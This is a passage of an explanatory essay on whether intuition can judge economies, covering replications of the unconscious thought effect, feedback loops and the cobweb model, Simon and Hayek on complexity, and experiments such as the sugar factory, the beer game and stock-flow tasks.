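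Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same results. They estimated the supposed effect from six experiments by its proponents. The new results fitted "no effect" 7.83 times better than they fitted that estimate, so a reader who started with even odds should end up about 89 per cent confident that there is no effect (7.83 ÷ 8.83).

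| Experiment | People | Best option after distraction | Best option after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijksterhuis, second flat experiment | 61 in these two groups | 59% | 47% |
| Six experiments by proponents, pooled | 322 | 62% | 31% |
| Nieuwenstein and colleagues | 399 | 62% | 58% |

The distracted students in the large experiment did as well as those in the proponents' experiments. But the people who deliberated did little better than guessing in the proponents' pooled results and almost twice as well in the large experiment. The comparison is rough because the choices were not equally hard in all the experiments, but it fits some critics' suspicion that the original effect came from unusually poor deliberation rather than any special skill in the unconscious.

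Nieuwenstein and colleagues then examined 61 results from published experiments, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The significant results in favour of distraction all came from smaller experiments. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction, but the small experiments' results were lopsided. If chance alone had scattered them, as many should have strongly favoured deliberation as strongly favoured distraction, but few did. A likely reason is that journals and researchers prefer surprising results. A standard correction, which adds estimates for ten presumably missing experiments, reduced the average to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that lopsided results mean missing studies, which nobody can check directly, but the result of the experiment with 399 students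 does not depend on that assumption.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that three minutes of thinking made so little difference because people make up their minds while they read the features, and then either recall their opinion or look for support for it. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. If this explanation is right, the experiments do not show that unconscious thought is as good as deliberation, because neither contributed much after the reading stopped.

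Doctors provide a more realistic test because they judge complicated cases for a living. In a 2010 study, psychology students diagnosed two cases from a psychiatric casebook more accurately after four minutes of a word puzzle than after four minutes of thought. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) pooled that study with later ones that included practising physicians. The average effect was 0.14, with a margin from −0.16 to 0.43, so it could have been zero. Distraction tended to help novices and hurt experts, the opposite of what proponents had predicted. Deliberation did not reliably help either. In one of the studies, half of the physicians who could think for as long as they wished took 7 seconds or less.

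Tests since 2020 have not restored support for the theory, although the effect still sometimes appears. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, gave 822 people the original task, with four flats and 12 features each, across three experiments. Distraction helped in the first two but not in the third. They also asked people what they had been thinking about, because someone doing a dull task may still think about the flats occasionally. In the first two experiments, people who thought less about the problem tended to judge the flats better, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers interrupted them to ask about their thoughts.

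Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) analyses the published literature as a whole. With a strict threshold for significance, 34 per cent of the test results were still significant, and an estimated share of only about 3 per cent of these were false findings. But the software that collected the results could not separate tests of the theory from other tests, so it is unclear how many of those 184 results support the theory.

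### What unconscious processes can combine

Unconscious processes may still contribute to thinking even though one theory about them has failed. *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought* (Banks, 2021) reviewed research on reasoning, judgement, choice and creativity and found the same three mechanisms throughout.

One mechanism is automaticity. Practice makes a mental procedure fast and nearly effortless, so an expert chess player notices a check without looking for it. Another is association with rewards. In one experiment, people saw symbols too briefly to tell them apart, each linked to winning £1, losing £1 or no money. Over many trials, they learned to respond to the winning symbol and avoid the losing one. The last is spreading activation, in which thinking of one idea brings related ideas closer to mind. Given the words "rat", "blue" and "cottage", people can often sense that a fourth word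 connects them before they think of "cheese".

Spreading activation may explain why setting a problem aside can help with creative tasks. Banks cites a meta-analysis that found this benefit, especially when people have to produce many ideas. An economist may well think of a new explanation for unemployment while out walking, but she still has to check whether it is true.

All three mechanisms draw on repeated experience, so they can lag behind when circumstances change. In one study, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they rated the stale popcorn worse. People with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, where the usual cues were absent. Similarly, a shopper's feel for prices, acquired over twenty years of low inflation, could mislead her when inflation rises.

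Banks derives what he calls the principle of integration from these mechanisms. It holds that unconscious thought is not sufficient when a problem requires people to combine ideas in unfamiliar ways. Even combining two words can be too much for unconscious thought. Deutsch, Gawronski and Strack trained people to classify words such as "party" as positive or negative, and people became faster with practice. But the extra time they needed for "no party" stayed the same, so reversing the meaning never became automatic. Economic reports contain many such reversals. For example, "inflation fell" means that prices are still rising, but more slowly.

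Banks allows one apparent exception. Given "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", people seem to conclude "the match is off" without conscious effort. He attributes this to a lifetime of practice with arguments of that form, so it fits his principle, which concerns unfamiliar combinations. He also thinks there is only equivocal evidence that unconscious thought can weigh and combine the features of flats, partly because people may have done some conscious analysis while the features were on the screen.

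### Is an economy like a flat?

In the flat experiments, each flat's value is the sum of the values of its features. The best flat in Dijksterhuis's second experiment scores 8 − 4 = 4, and each of the others scores 5 − 6 = −1. A balcony is worth the same whether the landlord is friendly or rude. Someone who reads the features one at a time can therefore keep a rough running impression of each flat, and that is enough to pick the best one. The people who watched stock prices had the same kind of task, because a stock's total gain is the sum of its separate changes.

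Effects in an economy do not simply add up. A tax cut may create jobs when many people are out of work, but mostly raise prices when firms are already producing all they can, so its value depends on the other features. Twelve features that count separately require twelve judgements, but if each pair can also affect the result, there are another 66 pairs to consider (12 × 11 ÷ 2). A person who has never met a particular combination has to work it out, and by Banks's principle that takes conscious thought.

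The experimenters also supply a complete list of features and make clear whether each one is good or bad. Much of economic analysis is finding out which factors matter and the direction of each one's effect.

Some economic decisions resemble choosing a flat. A family comparing mortgages or job offers has a limited number of options with features it can list, and it knows its own preferences. The replications imply that a few minutes of distraction will probably neither help nor harm its decision, and that a written comparison is likely to help more. A voter comparing party programmes has a harder task. She can count the promises she likes, much as the students tallied balconies and landlords, but whether a promise to cap rents is a good feature depends on what landlords and builders would do next, and the programme does not contain that information.

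## What makes an economy hard to reason about?

The effects of a rent cap are hard to judge because landlords, builders and tenants respond to one another. Such responses make an economy a complex system, whose parts affect one another so strongly that nobody can predict the whole by studying each part separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962) pointed out that a person may know the properties of every part and the laws by which the parts interact, and still find it hard to infer what the whole will do.

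### Loops, delays and stocks

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the first change. If a rumour leads some depositors to withdraw their money, the bank has less cash, which frightens others into withdrawing theirs. A loop can also weaken the first change, as when a shortage raises the price of bread, bakers bake more, and the price falls back. Anyone who follows one chain of causes at a time has to work through each loop repeatedly, with new numbers each time.

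A correcting loop that contains a delay can itself cause swings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* gives the example of a thermostat that still registers cold after the heating has come on. The heating runs too long and overheats the building, then the cooling runs too long, so the temperature swings even in steady weather. Jay Forrester, an engineer who became a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recognized the same problem at General Electric in the 1950s. He worked out by hand how the company's policies would affect production, inventories and employment, and found that they would cause swings even if customer demand stayed constant.

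For example, suppose a shop is 20 boxes short and deliveries take four weeks. If the manager orders 20 extra boxes every Monday until the shelves look full, she will have ordered 80 by the time the first 20 arrive. She then has 60 too many on the way, so she stops ordering, and her supplier sends workers home.

Accumulation causes a different kind of error. Some quantities, such as a government's debt, are stocks, which change only through flows in and out. The deficit is the flow that adds to the debt. If a government with a debt of 1,000 billion halves its deficit from 80 billion to 40 billion, its debt still rises, to 1,040 billion. A larger debt also incurs more interest, which can add to the debt in turn. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a government that borrows to pay all its interest will double its debt in a little over 14 years, even if taxes cover all its other spending.

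Equilibrium effects are the changes that follow when people and prices adjust to an initial change. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, found one in his computer model of a city. Cheap housing attracts poor people from elsewhere until jobs become so scarce that falling living standards stop the inflow. Residents then earn too little to maintain all the buildings, so some stand empty while others are overcrowded, and the empty ones occupy land that employers could have used. Forrester concluded that too much low-cost housing, rather than too little, was the basic cause of depressed city districts. In his model, building more low-cost housing, training schemes, job programmes and federal aid were all either ineffective or harmful.

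This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that people move until all areas are about equally attractive. If that is true, no city can stay much better than its surroundings for any class of resident. But if family ties or the cost of moving keep most people where they are, a housing programme could help them for decades.

### Stating assumptions and deducing consequences

Forrester thought that unaided judgement generally fails on systems with these features. He wrote that "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave". His explanation was that people had no need to understand systems with many interacting loops until very recently, and evolution did not give them the skill. He offered no direct evidence for this evolutionary account.

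Forrester also gave an explanation based on learning. People develop their intuition on simple systems, where causes are close to their effects, as when someone touches a hot stove and is burned immediately. In an economy, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in another industry, while something that merely happened at about the same time and place appears to be the cause. Forrester added that policies which help in the short run usually do harm in the long run, so a person who judges them by their first results will learn the wrong lesson. If intuition is poor because people developed it on simple systems, different training might improve it, whereas an evolutionary limit would be harder to overcome.

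Jay Forrester's most useful claim is that people are better at stating assumptions than at deducing their consequences. When he and his colleagues studied troubled companies, they found that managers generally understood their own part of the business and could explain what they were doing and why. They put the managers' policies into a computer model, and in many cases those policies alone were enough to produce the trouble. For example, a firm with falling sales might cut its service staff to save money, lose more customers as a result, and then cut again, even though each cut is sensible given what the manager can see.

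Forrester also built models of a single person's beliefs, and revised each one until the person agreed with every assumption in it. Even then, the model usually behaved in a way the person had not expected. He concluded that people struggle to understand social systems mainly because they cannot see what follows from the information they already have, rather than because they lack data. A computer can work out these consequences for them.

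This was a consultant's experience, not a controlled experiment, though psychologists have since run experiments on the same question. A computer also deduces only what its assumptions imply. *Magical systems thinking*, in Works in Progress, points out that Forrester's own model of the world economy ruled out the growth that followed.

### Two markets with one description

Even when two equations describe a market, it can be hard to see what the assumptions imply. Suppose farmers decide how much to plant by looking at last year's price. After a year of high prices they plant a lot, the large harvest sells cheaply, and they cut back. The next harvest is small and the price rises again. It isn't obvious whether the market will settle down.

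Let P be the price and Q the quantity. Buyers behave the same way in two markets, one for barley and one for onions:

Demand: Q = 100 − P

Barley supply: Q = 10 + 0.8 × last year's price

Onion supply: Q = −10 + 1.2 × last year's price

Suppose a bad harvest pushes the price in both markets to 60. Barley farmers then grow 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58, and buyers take 58 only at a price of 42. The next year farmers grow 10 + 0.8 × 42 = 43.6, and the price is 56.4. Onion farmers grow −10 + 1.2 × 60 = 62, so their price falls to 38, and the following year it rises to 64.4.

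| Years after the bad harvest | Barley price | Onion price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 42 | 38 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 44.88 | 32.72 |
| 4 | 54.10 | 70.74 |
| 5 | 46.72 | 25.12 |

Both markets balance at a price of 50, because farmers who expect 50 grow 50 and buyers will pay 50 for it. Barley settles towards that price, while onions swing ever further from it. Two lines of arithmetic explain why. If this year's price is 50 + d, then next year's price is:

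Barley: 100 − (10 + 0.8 × (50 + d)) = 50 − 0.8d

Onions: 100 − (−10 + 1.2 × (50 + d)) = 50 − 1.2d

So each year both prices move to the other side of 50, with the barley price ending up 20 per cent closer to it and the onion price 20 per cent further away. With a supply slope of exactly 1, the price would alternate between 60 and 40 for ever. The description in words fits all three cases equally well, so someone could know it by heart and still not be able to say in which market the price swings will grow. The onion equations cannot hold indefinitely, since after nine years they give a price below zero.

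Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern prices trace on a supply and demand graph. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, describes how a leading expert missed its main implication. In 1925 the American economist Henry Moore estimated supply and demand equations for potatoes, and he believed that such a market returns to balance after a disturbance. In 1930 the Italian economist Umberto Ricci worked the equations forward and found that the swings grew. Moore's supply slope was about 0.80 and his demand slope about 0.70, a ratio of 1.14, so each swing was about 14 per cent wider than the one before. Moore had not noticed what his own assumptions implied, a mistake Forrester later found managers making.

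Ricci also showed that a small change in the supply equation made the swings die out. Cutting Moore's supply slope by about an eighth would be enough. An estimate from farm statistics can easily be wrong by that much, so we can use the arithmetic to work out what to measure, but not always to tell whether the swings will die out.

Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, described price swings that shrink, grow or stay constant, and concluded that competition does not guarantee that a market will return to balance. He also warned that not every cycle in farm prices is a cobweb, since weather often affects field crop harvests more than last year's price does. Critics pointed out that merchants can narrow the swings by storing crops when prices are low and selling them when prices are high, and that growing swings could not last because producers would lose money. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler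 examined the British pig trade in 1935 and found that breeders tended to respond to changes in profit at once, without the lag the theory requires.

### People who react to forecasts and policies

The farmers in the cobweb model are also oddly slow to learn, since they go on using last year's price even though it misleads them every year. In 1958 Marc Nerlove let them revise their expectations only part of the way towards the latest price. Suppose the onion farmers go halfway. They begin by expecting 60, and the price turns out to be 38, so next they expect 49. They grow 48.8 and the price is 51.2. The year after that they expect 50.1, and the price is 49.88. The swings have almost gone, although the slopes of supply and demand haven't changed. When Nerlove estimated real markets this way, cotton and corn appeared stable, but wheat still did not.

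John Muth went further in 1961 and assumed that producers know the equations. A farmer who knows them can see that only one forecast, a price of 50, comes true if everyone acts on it. The prices of barley and onions then both settle immediately. Muth called such forecasts rational expectations, and they became a standard assumption in macroeconomics.

The same reasoning shows why publishing an economic forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a ministry correctly works out that next year's barley price will be 42 if it publishes no forecast, and then publishes that figure. If the farmers believe it, they plant only 43.6, and the price is 56.4.

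Policies also change people's expectations. If the government guarantees onion farmers a price of 50, they no longer have a reason to look at last year's price. An analyst who had learned their old habit from twenty years of data would predict swings that never come. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. It applies to experienced observers as much as to statisticians, because both have learned how people behaved under the old policy.

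Muth's farmers need to know only two equations. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, considers what a person would need to know to forecast an entire economy rationally. Suppose a house buyer wants to predict interest rates before taking out a mortgage. In models with many different households, interest rates depend on how much wealth each household holds, so the buyer would have to forecast the whole distribution of wealth. Economists have nicknamed this problem the "Monster equation" because it is so hard, and the best computer methods struggle with it. Moll concludes that real households cannot be solving it. He thinks they forecast prices directly, perhaps from past prices or by rules of thumb. If he is right, real people are somewhat like the farmers who watch last year's price, and their mistakes may partly cause booms and busts.

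### Predicting patterns

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek argued that a theory of a complex system on its own predicts only a general pattern. Predicting specific events also requires particular facts, and the more complex the system, the more facts it requires. His example was the theory of evolution, which cannot predict which species will appear but does rule some things out, such as horses suddenly beginning to have foals with wings.

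The barley market shows the difference between predicting a pattern and predicting a particular event. An observer who knows only that farmers plan by last year's price can predict that high and low prices will alternate if nothing else disturbs the market. This prediction can be tested, because several high prices in a row would count against it. To predict a price of 56.4, she also needs last year's price and every number in both equations. To make such exact predictions for a whole economy, she would need Hayek's missing facts, which are scattered among millions of people.

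In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that economists can measure only some of the things that matter, whereas physicists can usually measure whatever their theories say is important. His example was the theory that governments can secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He thought the theory was false, and that it had better statistical support than its rivals because the real causes of unemployment were harder to measure. Many economists would reject this example, but economists could still favor a false theory because its causes are easier to measure. Scheall argues that Hayek's work also implies that economic theory may itself be incomplete, in which case even perfect data would not produce exact predictions.

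Hayek and Forrester seem to disagree about data, since Forrester thought that people usually have enough, but part of the disagreement depends on the question being asked. Forrester mostly asked which way a company or a city would go, and rough figures are often enough to tell. They aren't enough when the system is close to the line between two outcomes. If the demand slope is 1, an economist who knows that the supply slope is between 0.4 and 0.6 can safely predict that the swings will fade, but one who knows only that it is between 0.9 and 1.1 can't tell whether they will fade or grow.

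### Studying the parts separately

Simon argued that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of groups of parts with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. If everything in an economy strongly affected everything else, nobody could study any of it.

His example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 25 and 15 degrees, and another has cubicles at 15 and 5. After a few hours the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After several days both are at 15. In the short run, someone can work out what happens in each room while ignoring the other. In the long run the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough to work out what happens.

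Simon thought that the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, plus some overall measures such as the average price level. A baker has to watch wages and the prices of flour and fuel, but can ignore the price of violins. Among 100 goods, there are 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. If the goods fall into ten groups of ten, and the groups affect one another only through their totals, that leaves 450 pairs of goods within the groups and 45 pairs of groups.

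He also suggested why such systems are common. Suppose two watchmakers each make watches with 1,000 parts. One makes stable units of ten parts and then joins them, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone rings. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. Things that grow out of stable units are therefore much more likely to be completed. In societies, limited human attention has a similar effect. Nobody can be closely involved with thousands of others, so the limits that make an economy hard to understand also keep it simpler than it might be.

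Simon recognized household spending as an exception in the economy because it has strong links to most industries. If a car factory closes, its workers buy fewer haircuts, restaurant meals and sofas, so the effects spread from one group to others. Economists can still handle this by giving consumption a special place in their models.

An economy is harder to reason about when the links between its parts change in strength. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size, as a problem for near-decomposability. Loans between banks are an example. While every bank is sound, a loan from one to another has little effect on either. If the borrower fails, the lender may fail too, which puts its own lenders in danger. An analyst who measured these links in a quiet year would have classed them as weak.

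Simon also acknowledged that complex systems without such groups, if they exist, may largely escape our observation and understanding. The world may therefore look divisible partly because people notice the parts that are.

### Using averages

Another way to simplify an economy is to replace many people with a few totals or averages. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built a model in which households with different amounts of wealth forecast interest rates and wages very accurately from summary figures such as average wealth. This works when most wealthy households save about the same share of any extra wealth, because moving wealth between them then hardly changes total saving.

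Reasoning from averages fails when small differences between people have large effects. Suppose two banks each have a cushion of 5 billion against losses, and each loses 2 billion. Both survive. If instead one has a cushion of 9 billion and the other 1 billion, the average is still 5 billion, but the second bank fails and may cause others to fail. Moll points out that economists' usual shortcuts do not suit questions about financial crises, where such effects matter most. He also doubts that real people forecast average wealth to predict prices.

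### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to calculate the prices at which supply matches demand for every good at once. They often use a model called the Fisher market, in which each buyer has a fixed budget and spends it on whatever they like best. When every unit of a good is worth the same to a buyer no matter how much of it they already have, fast methods always find these prices. Fast methods also exist for several other cases, including markets where a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for the others.

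A small change makes the problem much harder. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026), the value of extra units can fall in steps, so that a buyer might value his first loaf more than his third. Prices that balance such a market exist under mild conditions, and a computer can quickly check proposed prices. But finding prices that bring every good to within about 9 per cent of balance is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The follow-up paper, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), extends the result to prices within about 11 per cent of balance. It also shows that the problem stays hard if buyers' choices may be very slightly imperfect.

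The problem is hard even for a computer that is given every buyer's budget and preferences in full, so the obstacle is neither slow human thought nor missing data. But the result concerns the worst cases. Deligkas and colleagues proved it by designing artificial markets that imitate logic circuits, with a high price standing for 1 and a low price for 0. The proof does not show how often real markets are this hard.

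## How well do people run a simulated economy?

Forrester's low opinion of unaided judgement came from work with real companies, where nobody could rerun a year to see what a different decision would have done. In a laboratory, a researcher can write the equations for a small factory or economy, put someone in charge of it, and compare the results with those of a good strategy. These experiments also test the premise missing from the sceptical argument, that people's intuition has learned something true about economies. That premise would look much stronger if people could learn to run an economy they couldn't explain.

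### The sugar factory

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent thought he had found people like this. In 1977 he wrote that people who practised controlling a simulated system reached a reasonable standard, but that their ability to answer questions about it was "surprisingly poor". He and a colleague, Aston, published "Human control of a simulated economic system" the next year. The best-known test came from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, who asked people to run a sugar factory on a computer. On each turn the player chooses how many workers to employ and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The player does not know the equation behind it:

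Output this turn = 2 × workforce − output last turn

The workforce ranges from 100 to 1,200 workers in steps of 100, and output ranges from 1,000 to 12,000 tons in steps of 1,000. On about two turns in three, the computer also randomly raises or lowers output by one step. The goal is 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a hit.

The last term makes the factory hard to control. Suppose it has just made 6,000 tons, and the manager hires 900 workers because she wants 9,000 tons. Leaving out the random steps, she gets 12,000 tons (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If she keeps the same 900 workers, she next gets 6,000 tons (2 × 9 − 12 = 6), and output will keep alternating between the two. The right workforce lies halfway between the last output and the target. After 6,000 tons that means 700 or 800 workers, which would give 8,000 or 10,000 tons, and both count as hits. A player who always followed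 this rule would hit the target on about 25 turns out of 30 and miss only because of the random steps.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Better managers may even have given worse answers, since nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative, though only one was statistically significant. Broadbent and another colleague later proposed two modes of learning, one that is selective, effortful and reportable, and another that passively registers which events go together. Curtin's account of nonconscious learning in economic life relies on the same idea.

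Berry later helped to undermine part of this interpretation. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) point out that a manager who soon reaches 9,000 tons and stays there meets the same few situations repeatedly, while one who keeps missing meets many more of the 144 possible combinations of workforce and previous output. The questions cover the whole range (if the factory made 6,000 tons and you now hire 900 workers, what will it make?), so the worse manager can draw on memories of more cases.

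Buchner and colleagues had 38 students at the University of Bonn run a simulated factory for 60 turns. In the second half, students who met more different situations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.73 when the researchers set aside ten students who had either learned very little or done well at both tasks. However, they chose those students using the same two scores, so the selection probably produced some of that correlation.

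The students also knew more than the word "unconscious" suggests. They got about 5 of the 12 questions right, while guessing would have produced at most 3. In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group had a new output target in each round. These students remembered little about particular cases, but many of them had worked out that the smallest possible workforce always gives the smallest output, and the largest workforce the largest. This small piece of explicit knowledge let them answer questions about situations they had never met.

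Even the skilled managers missed the target on most turns. The Bonn students hit it on about 8 turns out of 30 in the first half and about 9 in the second. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers on every turn, whatever the factory did. These averaged 10.3 hits, because the random steps sometimes push output close to 9,000, where it tends to stay for a while. The comparison is rough, since every student faced the same sequence of random steps while each simulated manager had a different one. Still, the students finished far below the 25 hits that the halfway rule allows. Practice had taught them something they could not fully put into words, but someone who knew the equation and worked out each turn on paper would have beaten nearly all of them.

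### The beer game

In the sugar factory, each decision has its full effect on the next turn. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed the Beer Distribution Game, a board game in which the effects take weeks and depend on other people. MIT had used it for nearly three decades to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player fills incoming orders, then orders more beer from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries both take time, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

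Customers in the game bought four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end. The players turned this single increase into large swings in orders and stocks. Stocks ran out all along the supply chain, everyone ordered more, and by about week 25 the late deliveries had left them with far too much beer. Customer orders had risen by 4 cases a week, but factory orders rose by an average of 28 at their peak.

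The average team's costs were ten times Sterman's benchmark. The benchmark was the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the information the players had. Sterman used it because the game is too complicated to calculate the ideal strategy, which might have cost even less. He kept records from only 44 of the 192 players, after discarding games with bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to be more expensive, so the full group probably did somewhat worse.

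To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted the same kind of rule to each player's decisions:

Order = expected sales + a × (stock wanted − stock held) + a × b × (beer wanted on order − beer on order)

Here a is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and b is how fully she counts the beer already on order. Suppose she expects to sell 8 cases a week, holds 20 fewer than she wants, has 20 more on order than usual, and tries to correct half of any shortage. If she counts the beer on order in full (b = 1), she orders 8 + 10 − 10 = 8 cases. If she forgets about it (b = 0), she orders 18, and she will do much the same next week, because the first delivery still won't have arrived. Sterman compares this to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal every time the waiter passes.

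Players counted an average of 34% of the beer they had on order (b = 0.34), and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds. The factory manager of a team called Grizzly counted none of it. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and he later had 69 surplus cases in stock. The factory manager of a team called Suds counted all of it. His distributor ordered even more erratically than Grizzly's, but his own orders varied less than the distributor's. The two managers faced much the same problem, and the difference between them was mostly due to how much of the beer on order they counted.

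After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the public had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed the customers, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought they needed better forecasts of demand, but a perfect forecast would not have helped a player who forgot what she had ordered. The players had drawn the wrong lesson from the game, which is a serious obstacle to learning from experience.

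The players could reasonably blame surprise, time pressure and their dependence on three other people. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, removed much of the surprise by telling everyone how likely each level of demand was. The swings in orders still grew from the retailer back to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, each player made the investment decisions for a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. These players also produced large cycles, although nothing outside the simulated economy was cycling, and neglected investments they had ordered but not yet received.

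Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders, but he thinks the same mistake can arise across an industry, because each firm knows its own plans but not its competitors'. If ten developers notice a shortage of offices and each starts a tower, each may be acting sensibly on what he knows, and the city will still end up with too many offices.

### Towns and regions

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave his players far more power. *The Logic of Failure* (1989) describes experiments that put people in charge of Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa, and Lohhausen, an invented small town. Players in Tanaland typically improved medical care and the food supply. The population then grew until it needed more food than the region could produce, and famine followed. In Lohhausen, 48 people each served as mayor for ten simulated years, with very mixed results. The better mayors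 made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and checked how earlier decisions had turned out, while the worse ones jumped from problem to problem.

Lohhausen had more than a thousand linked variables, so it was more realistic than the sugar factory simulation. But its complexity makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody could work out the best policy to compare the mayors' decisions with. A mayor might also have asked more questions because things were going well and she had time.

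### People entering and leaving a shop

Sterman later joined a search for the smallest system that people misjudge. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) found that people misjudge even a system with one stock, one inflow, one outflow, and no delays or feedback loops. The numbers below, from one version of the problem, show how many people enter and leave a shop each minute. I added the last row, which the students did not see.

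| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

The shop keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 7, just before more people start leaving than entering, and emptiest at the end. Asked when it is fullest, many people choose minute 2, when the number entering exceeds the number leaving by the most.

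The first people to try the problem, in a 30-minute version drawn as a graph, were 173 graduate students at MIT and Harvard who had all studied calculus. Of these, 96 per cent read the graph well enough to say correctly when the most people entered. But only 44 per cent could say when the shop was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. About 30 per cent gave the moment of the greatest net inflow or outflow instead. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock must follow the same pattern as its flows.

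They then tested several possible explanations for the errors. Showing fewer minutes on the graph didn't help, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or a written description. Using a bathtub instead of a shop made no significant difference. In another experiment, undergraduates could leave as soon as they got everything right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. Only 16 per cent correctly said when the shop was fullest on their first try, and telling the others that they were wrong did not make them more likely to get it right on the second. A few still had wrong answers when the hour ended.

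In the simplest test, 10 people enter an empty shop every minute and 5 leave. Nearly half of 37 undergraduates could not say how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Most of those who failed wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

The conference paper *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* suggests that the way these problems present their numbers may hide what people understand. The table and the written version only partly answer that objection, since both still list the flows minute by minute. But the format does not easily explain the answer 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

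The same mistake matters for public debt. A voter who makes it will assume that a smaller deficit means a smaller debt, and ordinary experience does little to correct her. Cronin and colleagues calculate that the American deficit and debt rose together from 1950 to 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. Her rule of thumb would have seemed right for most of that time, but it would have failed when a government began to cut its deficit.

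### Students as central bankers

People have done much better at setting interest rates. Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev (2005), in *An Experimental Test Of Taylor-Type Rules With Inexperienced Central Bankers*, asked 138 people in Montreal to control inflation in a simulated economy whose numbers came partly from estimates for Canada. The players did not know it was an economy. They saw two containers of chips, A and B, and an instrument that tended to lower the level in both. Their job was to keep B at 5. A represented output, B represented inflation, and the instrument was the interest rate.

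The players could practise for as long as the 90-minute session allowed, and then played one game of about 50 turns for money. In one version of the economy, 56 of 68 players kept inflation under control, and in a slightly more complicated version, 58 of 70 did. The successful players' average penalty was about twice that of the best possible policy. The penalty for those who lost control was several hundred times larger than the successful players'.

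The two groups differed in how strongly they reacted to inflation. In this economy, spending depends on the interest rate minus inflation, which is roughly the real cost of borrowing. Suppose inflation rises by 2 points. If the player raises the interest rate by 0.3 points for each point of inflation, the rate goes up by 0.6, so the real cost of borrowing falls by 1.4, people spend more, and inflation gets worse. If she raises it by 1.1 points for each point of inflation, the rate goes up by 2.2, the real cost rises by 0.2, and spending slows. Successful players raised the rate by about 1.1 points per point of inflation on average. In the first version, players who lost control had raised it by only about 0.3 in the first half of the game.

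The best policy was to react by 3.2 in the first economy and by 5 in the second, far more strongly than the players did. But once a player's reaction was above 1, a stronger one earned her very little more. Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev calculate that in the first economy the players' average rule would earn 20.93 Canadian dollars and the best rule 21.50. The players also behaved almost identically in the two economies, although the best policies differed. They had learned one rough rule that happened to work well in both.

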